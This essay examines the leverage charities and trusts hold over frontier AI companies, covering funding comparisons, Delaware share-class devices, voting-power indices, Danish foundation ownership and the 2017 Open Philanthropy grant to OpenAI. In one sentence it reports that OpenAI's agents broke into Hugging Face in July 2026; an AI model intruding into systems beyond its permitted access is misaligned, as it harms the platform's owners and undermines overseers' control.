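# How much leverage small nonprofits have over frontier AI companies

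## Who are the small nonprofit stakeholders, and how does their money compare with the companies'?

A handful of companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and large listed companies such as Meta and Google's parent Alphabet build rival systems. Charities, trusts and campaign groups want a say in how these companies build, test and release their models. Nearly all of these groups are tiny compared with the companies, but a few hold legal powers that the largest investors lack.

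A small nonprofit stakeholder is any charity, trust or campaign group that has an interest in an AI company's conduct and little money relative to the company, whether or not it owns shares. Such a group has leverage if it can make the company decide differently from how it otherwise would have. If a group demands that a company delay a model, and the company had already planned the delay, the group had no leverage over that decision, even if it later claims credit. Leverage is as easy to overlook as to overstate, because a company may quietly drop a plan when it expects an objection, leaving no public record of the influence.

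### Four kinds of nonprofit

Such groups stand in one of four relations to a company:

- A donor or grantmaker pays for work on AI safety. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly spends the money of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz.
- An owner of ordinary shares has a financial claim on a company and usually a vote in proportion. The Against Malaria Foundation now receives shares in AI and biosecurity companies from Coefficient Giving, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).
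- A holder of special governance rights can do things that ordinary shareholders cannot. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company.
- An outside group with no stake owns nothing and appoints nobody. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, which jointly wrote Not For Private Gain (2026), a report on OpenAI's conduct, are two of these.

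One organisation can fill several of these roles. The OpenAI Foundation makes grants, owns ordinary shares and holds its special rights. The malaria charity received its shares because Coefficient Giving, which funds work on AI policy, gives such shares away by default to keep that funding independent of the companies the policy would affect. On this reasoning, a financial stake can reduce the credibility a nonprofit needs to influence anyone.

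### Boards, duties and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors is the small group at the top of its chain of authority. It hires and can dismiss the chief executive, approves the largest decisions, and should notice when something is going badly wrong, but it does not run the business from day to day. In an ordinary company the shareholders elect the directors, usually with one vote per share, so whoever owns most of the shares chooses the board. Even then, the owner acts through the board rather than directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* made this point about Anthropic, where an independent trust can elect and remove most of the directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive.

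Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty for someone else's benefit. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the company and its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors serve its charitable purpose. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it reached agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. Under those agreements, the OpenAI Foundation's directors owe their duties to the nonprofit, its mission and the public. Most of them also sit on the board of the for-profit company that the foundation oversees, where investors' returns count too. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to explain how these directors handle conflicts between the two sets of duties.

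A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both PBCs. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The duty to balance gives directors wide discretion. It protects a director who delays a profitable product for safety's sake, and it probably also protects one who weighs the same risks and releases the product anyway. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* described the status as allowing leaders to weigh humanity's interests against investors'. OpenAI's charter is stricter about safety and security decisions, in which its directors may consider only the mission.

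A nonprofit can control a business by owning shares in it, or by holding a special share that lets it choose the company's directors. It cannot sell shares in itself, because nobody may own it or take its profits, so it struggles to raise billions. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand its research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, after the 2025 restructuring the OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors, even though Microsoft's holding is slightly larger.

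Microsoft's position shows the difference between economic rights (a shareholder's claim on profits and sale proceeds) and control rights (the power to vote, appoint or remove directors, or veto a decision). The two usually go together, but at the AI companies they often do not, so comparing money alone can mislead.

### The scale of the money

The fullest count of philanthropic spending on AI safety is Manifund's list of thirteen funders, which totals about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion or so for 2026. Many entries are estimates, and the list counts some money twice because one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. The 2026 total also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by 1 November had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. If that money arrives,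 OpenAI's nonprofit parent will provide more than an eighth of the year's philanthropy for AI safety.

Large grants give a minimum estimate of a nonprofit's yearly income, since it may have other funding. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reported more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A grant record in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* shows $28.7 million over three years for FAR.AI, another research nonprofit. These three are among the better-funded nonprofits in the field. By comparison, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, recommended $63 million across 115 grants in its main 2026 round, an average of about $550,000 each.

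The companies' figures vary in quality. OpenAI itself announced its March 2026 round, but Bloomberg attributed the November 2026 valuation to unnamed sources, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) found no written statement from the company to support it. For 2025, Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) gave the total OpenAI had raised since its founding, and Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) gave its valuation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated the computing commitment in October 2025, according to a news report that Longterm Wiki preserves.

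Anthropic's numbers are firmer because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to file a prospectus. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reported the proceeds, including a private sale of shares alongside the public one. The $1.5 trillion valuation counts stock options and similar claims; without them it is $1.1 trillion. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) listed computing commitments of more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045, while the commentator thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, put the total nearer $800 billion. The 2025 funding round is the one Anthropic (2025) announced that September.

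In the table, the multiples in brackets divide each company figure by the philanthropic total for the same year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic spending on AI safety | $566M | $1.85B (expected) | Manifund |
| FAR.AI, one grant spread over its term | $9.6M a year | $9.6M a year | Longterm Wiki |
| Epoch AI, one grant spread over its term | – | $23M a year | Coefficient Giving |
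| Redwood Research, one grant spread over its term | – | over $35M a year | Coefficient Giving |
| OpenAI, money raised | $58B since founding, by December (100×) | $122B in March (66×) | Asianet Newsable; Nairametrics |
| OpenAI, valuation | $500B in October (880×) | $1.25T in November, unconfirmed (675×) | Business Standard; Nairametrics |
| OpenAI, computing commitments | $1.4T in October (2,500×) | – | Longterm Wiki |
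| Anthropic, money raised | $13B in September (23×) | $107B in November (58×) | Anthropic; Khaleej Times |
| Anthropic, valuation | $183B in September (320×) | $1.5T in November (810×) | Business Standard; Khaleej Times |
| Anthropic, computing commitments | $30B in November, Microsoft only (53×) | over $900B by 2045 (490×) | Business Standard; Business Today |

The larger multiples somewhat overstate the companies' financial advantage. A valuation is what investors think the whole business is worth, not money that managers can spend, and the computing commitments run for many years, whereas the grants are yearly. Actual spending is a fairer comparison. By Khaleej Times' figures, Anthropic spent about $14 billion on computing in the first nine months of 2026, roughly seven and a half times what philanthropists expect to give to AI safety in the whole year. According to Interfax-Ukraine's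 *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, OpenAI's adjusted operating loss for the third quarter alone was $10.9 billion. That is nearly six times the same philanthropic total.

The gap is far wider for a single group. Anthropic has committed more than $70 billion to computing over twelve months. That is about 2,000 times Redwood Research's yearly grant and 7,300 times FAR.AI's.

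The gap also narrowed at OpenAI and widened at Anthropic. Philanthropic spending roughly tripled between 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's valuation grew more slowly, so the ratio of its valuation to that spending fell from about 880 to 675, if the unconfirmed November figure is right. Anthropic's ratio rose from about 320 to between 590 and 810, depending on the valuation used. If money determined influence, nonprofits would have gained a little influence over OpenAI during the year and lost a good deal over Anthropic.

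### Two cases that do not fit the word "small"

The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring closed. By September 2026 Not For Private Gain put it close to $200 billion, more than a hundred times what the thirteen funders together expect to give in 2026. But the stake consists of shares in a company that has not yet listed, and the Foundation has been slow to spend or hire. In March 2026 it made its first full-time hires and announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year, about 0.5% of the stake. As of September it had no chief executive and no publicly known employee whose job was to help oversee the company. Manifund counted three publicly named people on the Foundation's AI resilience team, which handles its AI safety grants.

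A body in that position has formal authority, the legal right to decide. Whether it also has real authority, or actual influence over the outcome, depends partly on whether anyone there has the time and knowledge to question what the company's managers propose. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) similarly distinguishes holding a legal right to intervene from using it.

By contrast, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) holds a single special share, which lets it elect a majority of the company's directors and so gives it greater rights over the board than any outside investor has. NDTV Profit reported that the share carries no economic rights, so it gives the Trust no claim on a business that investors value at up to $1.5 trillion. Anthropic designed the Trust for five trustees, and the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes arrangements meant to insulate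 them from any financial interest in Anthropic.

### Money, or something else?

The evidence needs to show whether a nonprofit's influence over an AI company rises with its money or with its rights, information and allies. Rights are legal powers such as the Trust's. Information can come from access. For example, Redwood Research's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Allies may be state officials, employees or investors who can press a company harder than a nonprofit could alone.

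If money matters most, Coefficient Giving should sway the companies more than Encode AI does, and the Trust should hardly matter. If other things, such as legal rights, matter more, a trust with no economic stake could have more influence than a charity holding hundreds of millions of dollars in shares. Real cases will seldom separate the two so clearly, because money also pays for the lawyers and researchers who gather information and win allies, as the grant to Redwood Research does. The best evidence should come from stakeholders with much money and few rights, or the reverse, and company law allows both arrangements.

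## How can control of a company be separated from the money invested in it?

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations. Delaware largely lets a corporation set the relation between money and votes in its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Each share carries one vote by default, but under Delaware Code's *Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, a corporation may issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers. It must set out the terms in its charter or in a board resolution that the charter permits.

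Nearly every device described below is vulnerable to a change in the company's charter. Under the Delaware Code, the board must first adopt a resolution declaring the amendment advisable, and the shareholders then vote on it. A class of shareholders also votes separately if the amendment would adversely change its powers, preferences or special rights, a rule that Delaware's chief justice set out in a dispute over share classes at Fox and Snap (Seitz, 2024). A charity that holds the only share in its class can therefore block an attempt to rewrite that share's rights, but it may be unable to block a change that makes those rights matter less without altering their wording.

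### The devices and their weak points

The most familiar way is to give one class of shares more votes than another. Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 151* cites Facebook and Google, whose founders received shares with ten votes each while the public bought shares with one vote or none. If both classes earn the same dividends, a person who owns all the ten-vote shares needs only a little over 9% of the company to outvote everyone else, because each of those shares has as many votes as ten ordinary ones. Insiders who issue non-voting shares can keep control however small their economic stake becomes, as the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (2023) explains.

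Votes can also depend on who owns the share. At Bumble, a dating-app company, a share carries one vote, or ten if a "Principal Stockholder" owns it. A shareholder sued over this arrangement, and the judge, Laster, noted that only the founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, and the investment firm Blackstone qualified for the extra votes. The court upheld the arrangement, according to Troutman's *Delaware Court of Chancery Confirms Enforceability of Identity-Based Voting Stock*. The court drew on older cases including *Providence & Worcester Co. v. Baker*, in which the judges reasoned that if lawmakers had wanted to ban such restrictions, they would have put the ban in the statute's section on voting. If a nonprofit has votes of this kind, nobody can get its extra power by buying its shares, but this also means the nonprofit cannot sell that power if it needs money.

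Extra votes lose weight through dilution, when the company issues more voting shares to others. A shareholder with 40 of 100 votes drops to 32% if the company sells 25 new voting shares to other people. The charter caps the number of shares, so a large enough issue needs an amendment first, and the method of counting the vote on that amendment can decide the result. In *Salama v. Simon* (2024), a company planned to raise its cap if more shares voted for the change than against it. A shareholder argued that the charter required a majority of all outstanding voting power. If holders of only 60% of the votes take part, the company's method needs just over 30% of all votes in favour, while the shareholder's needs just over 50%. Small shareholders who don't vote count as opponents only under the stricter method.

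A charter can instead let one class of stock elect particular directors, even if that class has no other votes and no claim on profits. OpenAI's Class N stock and Anthropic's Class T stock both elect directors this way, though their terms differ. The class controls the board only while its seats are a majority. If it elects four of seven directors and the company then enlarges the board to nine, the other five can outvote them, so a well-drafted charter fixes the board's size or gives the class a majority of however many seats exist.

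On a staggered board, only about a third of the directors face election each year, so a holder who cannot dismiss directors mid-term may need two annual meetings to replace a majority. Companies once favoured staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the same delay can slow down a charity. A charter may also allow the company to redeem a class of stock, or buy it back without the holder's agreement. A nonprofit whose entire influence depends on one share should look for that clause first. A charter may also let other shareholders override the holders of that class. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

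Vetoes work differently because they can only block decisions. The charter or a contract lists actions that the company cannot take without a named holder's consent, such as a merger or a sale of its main assets. A charity with a veto over a merger cannot use it to make the company hire more safety researchers, unless a merger is proposed and the charity can bargain with its consent. Managers can sometimes get the same commercial result through an action that isn't on the list, perhaps by licensing a technology instead of selling it. They can also wait until the company is short of cash and then tell the charity that the company will become insolvent unless the charity consents.

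Supermajority rules raise the share of votes that certain decisions need, often to two-thirds. Anyone with more than a third of the votes then has a veto. A shareholder with 34% would lose that veto if their stake were diluted to 33%. The rule must also cover its own repeal, or a simple majority could delete it and then pass the disputed measure.

A purpose clause, such as the one in a public benefit corporation's charter, gives nobody a vote. It leaves directors so much discretion that its effect depends on precise wording and on somebody being able to enforce it. If no shareholder or public official is both entitled and willing to sue, the directors in practice judge their own compliance. The board and shareholders can also amend the clause unless the charter gives somebody a veto.

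Shareholders can transfer voting power without a special class of shares by granting a proxy, which authorises someone else to vote their shares while they keep the dividends and the sale price. American investment advisers routinely vote their clients' shares this way. William Chandler, who led Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in 2002 that shareholders could even sell their votes to the highest bidder. A nonprofit could therefore collect proxies from sympathetic employees or investors and vote a large block of shares without buying any. However, owners can usually withdraw a proxy, and if they sell their shares, the nonprofit can't vote those shares at later meetings.

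### A worked example with five shareholders

A shareholder's percentage of the votes can be a misleading measure of their power, even before a company creates special shares. In a hypothetical company, five shareholders, A to E, hold 40, 25, 15, 10 and 10% of the votes, and a proposal needs more than 50% to pass. By percentage alone, B appears to have two-thirds more power than C.

The Banzhaf index measures a shareholder's power by how often their vote changes the result. Lionel Penrose devised it in 1946, and it was later named after John Banzhaf. The calculation considers every possible group of shareholders who might vote yes. A shareholder is decisive in a winning group that would lose without their vote. The index is the shareholder's number of decisive cases divided by the total for all shareholders.

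Each shareholder faces 16 possible combinations of yes and no votes from the other four.

- A is decisive when the other yes-voters hold more than 10% and no more than 50%. That rules out four combinations: nobody else votes yes, only D does, only E does, or all four do. A is decisive in the other 12.
- B is decisive when the others hold more than 25% and no more than 50%. This happens in 4 cases: A alone, A with D, A with E, and C with D and E.
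- C needs the others to hold more than 35% and no more than 50%. This also happens in 4 cases: A alone, A with D, A with E, and B with D and E.
- D needs the others to hold more than 40% and no more than 50%. There are 2 cases: A with E, and B with C and E.
- E has the same number of votes as D and is likewise decisive in 2 cases.

The total is 24, so A's index is 12/24, or 50%. B and C each score 4/24, about 17%, and D and E each score about 8%. C has as much power as B despite holding ten percentage points fewer votes, because any losing group without either of them that would win by adding B would also win by adding C. The Shapley–Shubik index, which counts how often each shareholder tips a group into a majority when shareholders join one at a time, gives the same shares here.

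If the company's founders receive a special share worth 50.1% of all votes, the original five investors keep their money in the company and divide the remaining 49.9% in the old proportions. The founders then decide every ordinary vote, even if all five investors oppose them, so each investor's index falls to zero. Anthropic's founders hold a share of this kind. The table also shows the result for decisions that need at least two-thirds of the votes.

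| Holder | Votes at first | Index at first | Votes after founders' share | Index, simple majority | Index, two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | – | – | 50.1% | 100% | 55% |
| A | 40% | 50% | 20.0% | 0 | 18% |
| B | 25% | 17% | 12.5% | 0 | 14% |
| C | 15% | 17% | 7.5% | 0 | 5% |
| D | 10% | 8% | 5.0% | 0 | 5% |
| E | 10% | 8% | 5.0% | 0 | 5% |

Under the two-thirds rule, the founders can block any proposal but need allies to pass one. A's support is enough, as is B's combined with that of any one of the smaller holders. An investor with no power over the choice of directors can therefore matter a good deal when the company wants to change its charter, if the charter requires a two-thirds vote for changes.

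Next, suppose a charity receives one share that has no economic rights but elects four of the company's seven directors. The founders, with their 50.1%, choose the other three, and the five investors, who supplied all the money, cannot elect any. If the charity's four directors vote together, they win every ordinary board vote, including a vote to dismiss the chief executive. But four is a bare majority. If one of them breaks away and the founders' three directors vote together, the board consists of two blocs of three and one independent director. Any two of these can outvote the third, so the lone director has an index of one-third, the same as either bloc.

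The charity and the founders can also block each other's changes to the charter. An amendment needs both a board resolution, which the charity's directors can refuse, and a shareholder vote, which the founders can defeat. The original terms are therefore hard to change, so a charity can gain more by shaping the first draft than by most of what it could do afterwards.

The index leaves out several things that affect power. It treats every combination of votes as equally likely, although investors with similar interests tend to vote alike. It ignores bargaining, in which a shareholder with no decisive vote trades support on one issue for a concession on another. It also ignores exit, such as when an investor refuses to fund the next round or employees resign. Either may make the board reconsider, even with an index of zero. Finally, it assumes that voters know which result they want, but the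 directors a charity elects may not know enough to judge what managers present to them.

### Formal and real authority

Economists commonly explain that last problem by distinguishing formal authority from real authority. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models it with a principal, such as a board, and an agent, such as the company's management. The agent looks into several possible projects and recommends one. The principal can always overrule the recommendation, and also chooses how much effort to spend learning about the projects.

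If the principal learns what each project is worth, she picks the one she likes best. If she learns nothing and the agent is informed, she approves his recommendation, because at least one project would be very bad for her and she cannot tell which. If the principal is informed with probability E and the agent with probability e, the principal really decides with probability E and the agent with probability (1 − E) × e, although the principal always holds the legal right to decide.

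Suppose a nonprofit's directors can judge 20% of proposals for themselves and managers understand 90%. The directors then decide 20% of cases, and the managers' preference goes through in 72% (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8%, nobody knows enough to go ahead. If the directors become able to judge 40% of proposals, perhaps by hiring staff, the proportion decided by managers falls to 54% without any shares changing hands.

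How much this matters depends on how far the two sides' interests agree. In the model, the principal gets a value of B from her favourite project and some fraction of B, on average, from the agent's favourite. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect

B × [E + (1 − E) × e × α],

where α is that fraction. With α at 0.7, doubling E from 20% to 40% raises her expected value from 0.70B to 0.78B. With α at 0.2, it rises from 0.34B to 0.51B, a gain more than twice as large. Information is therefore worth most to a nonprofit that disagrees with the company it oversees.

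The same nonprofit may also find information hardest to get. Aghion and Tirole show that when interests diverge enough, an agent may tell less to a principal who has formal authority, for fear that she will use the information to overrule him. Closer supervision also weakens the agent's incentive to investigate projects, since she may discard his findings. Even when everyone is candid, real authority can shift to the agent if the principal has too many matters to supervise or must decide too quickly to investigate. Directors who wait for the final documents before getting involved usually have to approve them. Splitting control among several superiors also weakens it, especially if they must all agree before they step in.

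One of this theory's assumptions fits AI safety poorly. The principal approves proposals she does not understand because the agent's favourite project benefits her on average. A nonprofit might believe that a few of a company's proposals could do enormous harm. If so, α could be negative, and the nonprofit would do better to refuse proposals it could not check than to approve them. A board would need courage to follow that rule, because it would also reject many harmless and profitable products.

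### Foundations that control companies

Nonprofits have long controlled large businesses, especially in Denmark. These nonprofits are usually industrial foundations, which are independent and exist mainly to preserve a company. According to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*, Denmark has more than 1,300 foundations, of which about 400 own companies. The drug company Novo Nordisk, the bioindustrial company Novonesis and the brewer Carlsberg are publicly traded, and each has a foundation that holds less than a third of its capital but a clear majority of its votes.

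| At the end of 2025 | Foundation's share of capital | Foundation's share of votes | Votes per A share and B share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | 28.1% | 77.3% | 10 and 1 |
| Novonesis | 25.5% | 63.4% | 10 and 1 |
| Carlsberg | 30% | 78% | 20 and 2 |

The holdings come from Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* and Carlsberg Group's *Annual Report 2025*. The votes per share at the two Novo companies come from Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group*. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns its shares through Novo Holdings, an investment company. Each of these foundations has a Banzhaf index of 100% on any decision by simple majority.

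Dilution only slowly weakens the control of an owner whose shares carry ten times the normal votes, as Carlsberg's A shares do. The Carlsberg Foundation holds about 98% of them. To reduce the foundation's share of the votes to half, the company would have to issue about 240 million new B shares to other investors, nearly twice as many shares as it has now. The foundation would then own less than 11% of the capital. A member of the foundation's board also sits on Carlsberg's supervisory board, so the foundation is represented when the company discusses its plans.

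The Novo Nordisk Foundation states that its articles oblige it to keep a controlling interest in both companies, so it could not limit its losses by selling its entire stake, as an ordinary investor could. Novo Holdings' assets shrank by 34% in 2025, from 1.06 trillion kroner to 694 billion, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd in wake of* (2026). Novo Holdings attributed the fall mainly to Novo Nordisk's share price.

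*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) provides the most detailed evidence on how such companies behave. It followed 394 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2012 and compared them with tens of thousands of others. In a given year, 1.5% of the foundation-owned companies closed or merged into another firm, compared with 2.8% of the rest. They also relied less on debt, with shareholders' equity averaging 52% of their assets, compared with 42% at the other companies. Fewer of their managers left, after allowing for the number of managers. More left after a loss-making year, and this reaction was stronger than in family firms, perhaps because a foundation can replace a manager more easily than a family can replace a relative.

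A foundation-owned company had a 30% chance of lasting beyond 40 years, compared with 10% for other companies. Part of this gap is an artefact, because founders typically hand a company to a foundation about 30 years after starting it, so companies that failed earlier never became foundation-owned. To account for this, Thomsen and colleagues also compared only companies that had reached the age of 30. By 60, about 80% of the other companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones.

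Even this comparison cannot show that foundations make companies last. Founders may choose a foundation because they already run a stable company and want to keep it stable. The difference between foundation-owned companies and family firms in the yearly rate of closures and takeovers was also too small to be statistically reliable. An index of long-term behaviour, which combined measures of investment, employment and finance, averaged 0.48 for foundation-owned companies and 0.46 for others. Most of that small advantage came from cautious finance. Large foundation-owned companies scored lower on investment than other large companies, although the data on research spending were limited.

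The evidence on performance is weaker still. Thomsen and colleagues did not test whether long-term behaviour brought better financial results, and relied on earlier studies for their view that foundation-owned companies can compete. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) disclosed in *Corrigendum* that nine industrial foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped pay for the project. The Carlsberg Foundation has also backed an international study of such owners, which it describes in *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. This funding does not make the survival figures wrong, but they would be more persuasive if researchers without such funding replicated them.

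The Danish cases show that a nonprofit can keep control of a large listed company with a minority of its capital, but they are much weaker evidence that it will use that control to restrain the company. An industrial foundation wants its company to prosper and survive, so it rarely has to choose between its purpose and the business. A nonprofit concerned with AI safety might have to ask for a delay that costs billions.

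Danish foundations also have an easier financial task. Thomsen and colleagues thought this form of ownership unsuitable for many companies, because it requires a business that can fund much of its growth from its own cash flow. A company that needs as much outside money as OpenAI does must keep returning to investors, who can demand changes to the nonprofit's rights each time as a condition of investing.

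## Does giving money or holding shares buy a nonprofit a say?

### A $30 million grant and a board seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, spread equally over three years. OpenAI was then purely a nonprofit and had no shares to sell. Holden Karnofsky, the grantmaker's executive director, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the work the grant funded.

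OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and the grantmaker responded with this larger proposal. It wanted to be close to the few organisations in industry that were openly trying to build AI powerful enough to transform society, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, fitted that description best. It reasoned that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It also thought plans for ten or more years ahead were so unreliable that it preferred to be in a position to react to events than to commit to one line of research.

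Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), study of future policy problems, and good basic research. The grantmaker promised informal yearly reviews and a fuller one before any renewal. It planned to ask, among other things, whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did.

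There is little public evidence of how much influence Karnofsky's board seat gave him. In early 2018 OpenAI listed four directors, Karnofsky and three of its founders, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. A quarter of the board's votes is a large share for $30 million, but the three founders could outvote him whenever they agreed. The weekly visits may have given him more influence than the vote, since in Aghion and Tirole's model, real authority goes to whoever is informed. Karnofsky's defenders credit him with keeping safety and governance on the leadership's agenda, but concede that it is hard to prove what the board would have done without him. OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary during the three years of the grant. Whether Karnofsky shaped the terms would be a good test of the seat's influence, but boards rarely publish their deliberations.

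Open Philanthropy had unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The obvious criticism is that Open Philanthropy could not judge OpenAI independently, because it had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify the leading laboratories, and at least two of those advisers worked at OpenAI.

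In the grantmaker's defence, it published these ties alongside the grant and had consulted other organisations, including safety groups and AI laboratories. It also argued that existing relationships would help the two sides talk. That is probably true, and anyone seeking influence through access needs such relationships. The disclosure helps outsiders decide how far to discount the grantmaker's judgement, but it doesn't give them an independent one.

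Another criticism concerned what OpenAI gained. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the grant was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have wanted something else, which he thought was the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. By his count, the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's own remark that OpenAI had significant other sources of revenue fits his premise. If he was right, Open Philanthropy got the seat partly by letting OpenAI benefit from its reputation. That could still have been a fair exchange for a vote and weekly access, but few charities could make it, because few have an endorsement that an AI company wants.

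Karnofsky later said that he held the seat for a few years. The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and then founded Anthropic, where Daniela Amodei is president. Karnofsky's family tie to OpenAI was now a tie to a competitor, which would have made the seat hard to keep, whether or not that was why he gave it up. The published terms gave the grantmaker no right to keep a seat after the money ran out or to choose his successor. Whatever influence the grantmaker had depended on Karnofsky himself and on the board's willingness to have him.

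### Billions of dollars without a vote

A much larger investment bought less formal power at Anthropic. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, invested roughly $500 million, nearly 17 times the OpenAI grant, and got few votes or none. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at about 8%. FTX then went bankrupt, and in 2024 the people winding it up auctioned nearly 30 million of the shares for $884 million to raise cash for its creditors, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. A nonprofit that relies on a friendly investor may therefore see that investor's shares sold to the highest bidder.

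Amazon and Google have invested even more. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) puts Amazon's investment at $13 billion, with up to $20 billion more to come, and Google's at $12 billion, with up to $30 billion more. Google paid $10 billion of that $30 billion in a private share purchase at the time of the listing. Amazon and Google would then own 14.7% and 13.7% of Anthropic, respectively.

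All these shares belong to Anthropic's Class N, which has the same economic rights as the Class A shares sold to the public but no votes on ordinary matters. (OpenAI's Class N stock is unrelated.) As at Bumble, the votes depend on who owns the share. A Class N share becomes a voting Class A share once Amazon or Google sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so a pension fund could buy a block of shares from Amazon and vote them the next day.

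Amazon and Google made much of their investment in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Some of the notes convert at about $2.09 a share and others at $5.05. Anthropic marketed its shares to the public at $70 to $78, roughly 14 to 15 times the higher conversion price. Amazon's stake would be 23.8% if it converted every note, but its agreement caps its ownership at 12%. Google's cap is 14.99%.

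Amazon's 14.7% stake exceeds the 12% cap if both percentages count the same shares. Press accounts of the filing do not explain the discrepancy. The cap may apply only to conversions of notes, or it may count shares differently. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* quotes Anthropic as saying that Amazon "has elected not to waive" the cap, which suggests that Amazon had a choice. If so, the cap is poor evidence that Anthropic was defending itself against Amazon. Amazon may have wanted to stay below some accounting or antitrust threshold, and it keeps the economic benefit of the unconverted notes.

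Amazon and Google still have some power over Anthropic. Amazon owns 33.9% of its Class N shares and Google 31.6%. Under the Delaware rule on class votes, their combined holding of nearly two-thirds is enough to block an amendment that would adversely change the class's special rights. They also have commercial leverage that no charity has. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud computing and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. Because Anthropic depends on both companies for its computers, it has reason to listen to them.

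The promised money carries conditions too. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus let Google tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Amazon's further payments depend on computing capacity. Anthropic redacted the targets. An investor who still owes an instalment has more leverage than one who has already paid, because it can withhold the money if the company misses its target. These conditions reward growth, whereas a nonprofit might want Anthropic to slow down. Open Philanthropy also paid OpenAI in instalments, at $10 million a year, and planned to decide on renewal at the end, but OpenAI could replace that money far more easily than Anthropic could replace $30 billion.

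Amazon has no votes at Anthropic, but it recorded $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on the company in the first quarter of 2026 alone (Fortune, 2026). An investor satisfied with that return and a large cloud contract may not care much about having a say in which safety tests Anthropic runs, so Amazon's lack of votes doesn't prove that it asked for them and was refused.

### Foundations that bought shares

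After FTX collapsed, three American foundations bought some of its Anthropic shares at auction. The Ford Foundation paid $5 million, Omidyar Network $1.5 million and the Nathan Cummings Foundation $1 million. Their combined $7.5 million bought just under 250,000 shares at about $30 each, which was less than 1% of the auction and less than 0.1% of Anthropic.

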